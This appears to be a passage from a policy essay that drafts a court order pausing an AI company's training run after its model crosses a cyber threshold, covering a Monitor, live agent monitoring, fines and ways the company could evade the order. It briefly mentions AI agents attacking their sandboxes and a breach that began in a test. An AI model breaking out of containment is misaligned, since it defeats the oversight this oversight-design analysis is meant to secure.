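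The rival may also catch up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Company A leads by three months, a six-week pause uses up nearly half its lead, and a two-week pause uses up about a sixth. The risk of losing that lead is a strong reason to keep the pause as short as the repairs allow, but a weak reason not to pause at all, particularly when the company could have installed the safeguards before its model reached the threshold.

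The easiest way to get around an order is to relabel the training run. A company under pressure to finish might call it an evaluation, a data-collection exercise or routine maintenance of an older model. Some of these descriptions would be true, because reinforcement learning, testing and data collection use much of the same software. An order should therefore define training by its effect on the model's weights.

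### A model order for Company A

Suppose California's attorney general has persuaded a judge to stop Company A's run. The order might read as follows:

1. Company A must not train the Model. "Train" means to change a model's weights by any method. "The Model" means the model that crossed the cyber threshold in Company A's test, every later version of it, and any model built from its weights or trained on its outputs.
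2. Company A must not let the Model run code or use a network, in a test or in its own work, except under clause 3.
3. Company A may run the Model, without changing its weights, to build or test the safeguards in clause 6. It must use an isolated network and no more than 200 chips, tell the Monitor the purpose a day in advance, and keep the results out of later training.
4. Company A must not give the Model's weights to anyone else, or arrange for anyone else to do what this order forbids.
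5. The court appoints [name] as Monitor. Company A must give the Monitor access to its staff, training logs, saved weights and power records, and must report any breach to the court within 24 hours of discovering it.
6. Company A may resume when the Monitor confirms that the run's network has no connection to any outside system, and that live monitoring covers every agent and stops the run within 30 minutes of an alert that staff cannot show to be false. The Monitor must answer within three days of a request, and either side may ask the judge to review the answer.
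7. This order ends after 30 days unless the judge renews it after a hearing.
8. If the judge finds that Company A is in breach, it must pay $50 million for each further day until it complies.

The Monitor can easily check compliance with Clause 1, since the saved weights will show whether the Model has changed. The clause also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the first. In a real order, the judge would add the date and score of the test.

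Clause 2 is the hardest to justify legally because Company A promised only to stop training. The attorney general would point out that the July breach began in a test, and that an unmonitored agent is just as dangerous when nobody is updating its weights. A cautious judge might still remove the clause and wait for evidence that Company A's tests pose a danger.

Clause 3 lets engineers test their repairs against the model they are trying to contain. The limit on chips matters because the company might cheat. At the rate assumed in the MIRI draft treaty, 2,000 chips, only 2% of a 100,000-chip cluster, could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, more than the estimate for training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. The clause also rules out alignment training, which changes the weights. That is a small loss over two weeks but would be a mistake in a six-month pause.

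Clause 4 prohibits the company from moving the run elsewhere. Clause 5 relies on people and logs, the two checks that are ready now, and uses the power meter as a backup.

Clause 6 takes both safeguards from Company A's commitment and adds a stopping time, so that everyone knows what counts as working monitoring. The company can't reasonably call this impossible, since OpenAI requires similar monitoring for its most capable models. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the agents it monitors. The three-day limit prevents a slow Monitor from turning a two-week pause into a two-month one, and clause 7 requires the attorney general to justify any longer delay.

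The fine in clause 8 has to be higher than the cost of complying. A day's delay cost the developer about $36 million in the earlier six-week example, so paying a fine of $1 million a day would be much cheaper than complying. The fine also stops growing as soon as Company A complies, which makes it more likely to count as civil than a fine for past breaches. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court held that $52 million in fines for a union's past breaches of a complicated order were criminal and required a jury trial, although the judge had announced the rates beforehand.

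#### The two clauses that are easiest to evade

Company A could get around clause 1 by taking a copy of the model saved a week earlier, before the threshold test, training it slightly differently and calling the result a new model. The saved copy is neither a later version of the Model nor built from its weights. The commitment does not forbid this either, at least until the new model crosses the threshold. The judge could respond by requiring the cyber test every few days on any model from the same pre-training run, with an immediate stop if one crosses the threshold.

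Clause 3 is vulnerable because almost any cyber experiment can pass as safety research. OpenAI's agents were doing real safety work when they attacked its sandboxes in September, but they were also practising the skills that a cyber threshold measures. Company A could run similar tests and quietly save the successful attacks for later training. Clause 3 forbids that, but the Monitor would struggle to find a few thousand transcripts in an enormous training set, and might have left by the time the company used them. The order could require Company A to hand over the transcripts and delete its own copies, but its engineers need them to fix the flaws.
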